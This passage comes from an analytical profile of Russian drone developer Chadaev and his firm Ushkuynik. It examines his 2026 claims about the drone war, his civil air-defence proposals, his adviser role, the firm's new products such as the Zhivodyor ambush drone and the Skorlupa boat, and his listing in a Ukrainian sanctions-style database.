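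As for false reports, the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, claimed in April that Russian troops had captured more than 1,700 square kilometres and 80 settlements since early 2026. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 21, 2026* (2026) found evidence for 381.5 square kilometres and 13 settlements. Gerasimov's public exaggeration does not prove that officers below were deceiving him, though it would be odd if their reports were scrupulously accurate. In the same weeks, a Russian blogger wrote that the defence minister, Andrey Belousov, had told Putin that the situation was "critical" and that Ukraine had a significant technological lead. If so, bad news was reaching the Kremlin, which would weaken Chadaev's argument, but nobody has confirmed the conversation.

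### Alarm and interest

Freedman asks whether the Russian alarm was panic, an attempt to get the Kremlin to shake up drone development, or an explanation for a stalled offensive. In Chadaev's case, an attempt to influence the Kremlin fits best, because he blamed Russian officials and proposed changes. Someone looking for an excuse would have blamed Western aid. Chadaev also stood to gain from the changes, since his centre develops new designs and would be among the first to profit if the ministry bought untested ones more readily.

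This interest does not discredit his main claim, which people with no stake in Ushkuynik share. In May, ISW judged in *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) that Ukraine had "re-secured an overall drone advantage" and that Russian gains were approaching zero. The Ukrainian analyst Bielieskov had reached a similar view a month earlier in *Ukraine is winning the drone war with strike campaign behind Russian lines* (2026). The interest matters more for his proposal to buy untested designs, which has the least independent support of anything in the post and is the part he would earn money from. However, Ushkuynik already had a proven drone in mass production and was doing well under the existing rules.

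### Air defence outside the Defence Ministry

Over the summer Chadaev turned to the defence of Russia itself. Drones had attacked Moscow and more than twenty regions from the south to the Urals between the start of the year and late April, according to official reports cited in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Deep in Russia Grow Public Alarm*.

In a radio interview at the end of June, reported by the news site Life.ru, he said that most existing defences worked well against propeller drones flying at 130 to 140 kilometres an hour, but that faster targets would become more common and require faster interceptors. He also worried that satellites could easily spot Russian radars, allowing Ukraine to plan routes around them, and that Russia could not cover every direction. He therefore wanted passive sensors, which pick up a drone's sound, heat or image without sending out a signal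 and are hard for satellites to find.

In early July he told *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Russia needed a civil air defence outside the Defence Ministry's control. He also called for retaliation, saying that battles are not won in defence and that if Ukraine tried to give Russia a hot summer, Russia would make Ukraine's summer "hell". He was pleased that Russia's long-range Geran drones had begun to destroy Ukrainian energy infrastructure. Vesti, the state television news site, said Ukrainian fighters used this infrastructure, but civilians also depend on it.

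In September he added detail to the civil scheme, telling TASS that detection was too fragmented and that the country should start by appointing a single operator for all its sensors. He said Rostelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, and the big mobile operators already had the infrastructure, and the result could resemble Flightradar, the website that shows aircraft on a live map (Lenta.ru). A few days later he answered the objection that civilians should not be given weapons. He said that for each armed person, 10 to 15 others install sensors, run radars, track targets and guide interceptors, so the work is mostly engineering and civilians "can and should" do it (Lenta.ru).

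The staffing argument is sensible, but it does not resolve the problem. Under the laws of war, civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack, and guiding a weapon to its target comes close to that. A public map would also show Ukraine which of its drones Russia had failed to notice. The Kremlin has responded to drone attacks by restricting mobile internet, which would cut many people off from the map when they needed it.

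### Adviser to the transport minister

Vesti's report on the July interview described Chadaev as an adviser to the transport minister as well as a developer of the KVN. The minister, Andrey Nikitin, had governed the Novgorod region, where Ushkuynik is based, until February 2025. That may be how the two came to work together, although the date and terms of the appointment are unclear. The ministry had reason to want advice on drones, because attacks repeatedly closed Moscow's airports that spring and damaged oil terminals at the Baltic ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga. A civil air defence outside the Defence Ministry would presumably have given a civilian department like the transport ministry a larger role.

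Nikitin was minister only briefly. On 19 October Kommersant reported that Dmitry Yadrov, a former head of the civil aviation agency, was the proposed new minister and that Nikitin would become a deputy prime minister. In November Nikitin was preparing a large meeting on the national drone project, which involves several ministries (Vesti). If Chadaev still had access to Nikitin, it was now more valuable. It is unknown whether Chadaev remained an adviser at the ministry. When RIA Novosti wrote about him that month, it mentioned only his post at Ushkuynik.

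### The Zhivodyor, the Skorlupa and other products

Ushkuynik showed several new products at a technology congress in September. The main one was the Zhivodyor ("Flayer"), a fibre-optic drone built for ambushes. It lies hidden for a long time, detects an approaching vehicle by its engine noise, then takes off to strike. Yuzhny Federalny reports that the drone was already in serial production and that a robotic assembly line inside a shipping container can make up to 400 a day.

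Five months earlier Chadaev had counted ambush tactics among Russia's costly mistakes. A cheaper drone that listens for its target might be his answer, since nobody would need to watch a camera for hours, but the report gives no price. The production figure is a capacity of 400 drones a day per container, or 12,000 a month, so about four containers could match the 50,000 KVNs a month that he had claimed in 2025. Robots can save labour but don't lower the price of cable, which by then was probably the tighter limit.

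The Skorlupa ("Shell") is a small uncrewed boat. Ten disassembled boats fit into a light van, and each takes about four hours to assemble. It can carry 250 kilograms of explosive and four attack drones up to 200 kilometres, and its operator uses the same control unit as for the KVN. It is less clear how the operator stays in contact over that distance, because it is many times the length of any cable the KVN is known to carry and Russia no longer has Starlink.

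The Paseka ("Apiary"), a system for vehicles, has 12 small mortars that fire nylon nets, four metres square, at drones 10 to 30 metres away. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses that 20-metre band in about 0.7 seconds, so the system has to react almost instantly. At night it also needs a thermal camera.

In April Chadaev had called for a network of aerostats (tethered and free-floating balloons), and in September he announced that Ushkuynik was developing a series of hard-to-detect ones to relay signals and carry cameras, microphones and jammers (Life.ru). That month he also spoke of a new Russian interceptor, the Krechet, with a top speed of 450 kilometres an hour, more than three times that of the propeller drones he had discussed in June.

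### The Ukrainian database

On 12 November 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Ukrainian military intelligence had added Chadaev to War and Sanctions, its public database of people and companies that support Russia's war. Ukrainian military intelligence accuses him of organising the development, testing and delivery to the front of drones, electronic warfare equipment and software, and says he started a network of training centres for drone operators. Most of this matches what he says about himself, and the training centres fit Dronnitsa's original aim of forming a corps of instructors.

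An entry in the database does not freeze anyone's assets. The European Union and Switzerland had already taken that step against Ushkuynik in 2025.

Chadaev told RIA Novosti that he was happy to be on the list and took it as recognition of his services to his country. He said all the decent lads used to be on Myrotvorets, an older Ukrainian website that lists people it regards as enemies, but that it had begun to take just anyone. Earlier that month the agency had collected reactions from two other people recently added to the new list, the game-show host Leonid Yakubovich and the pop singer Shaman.
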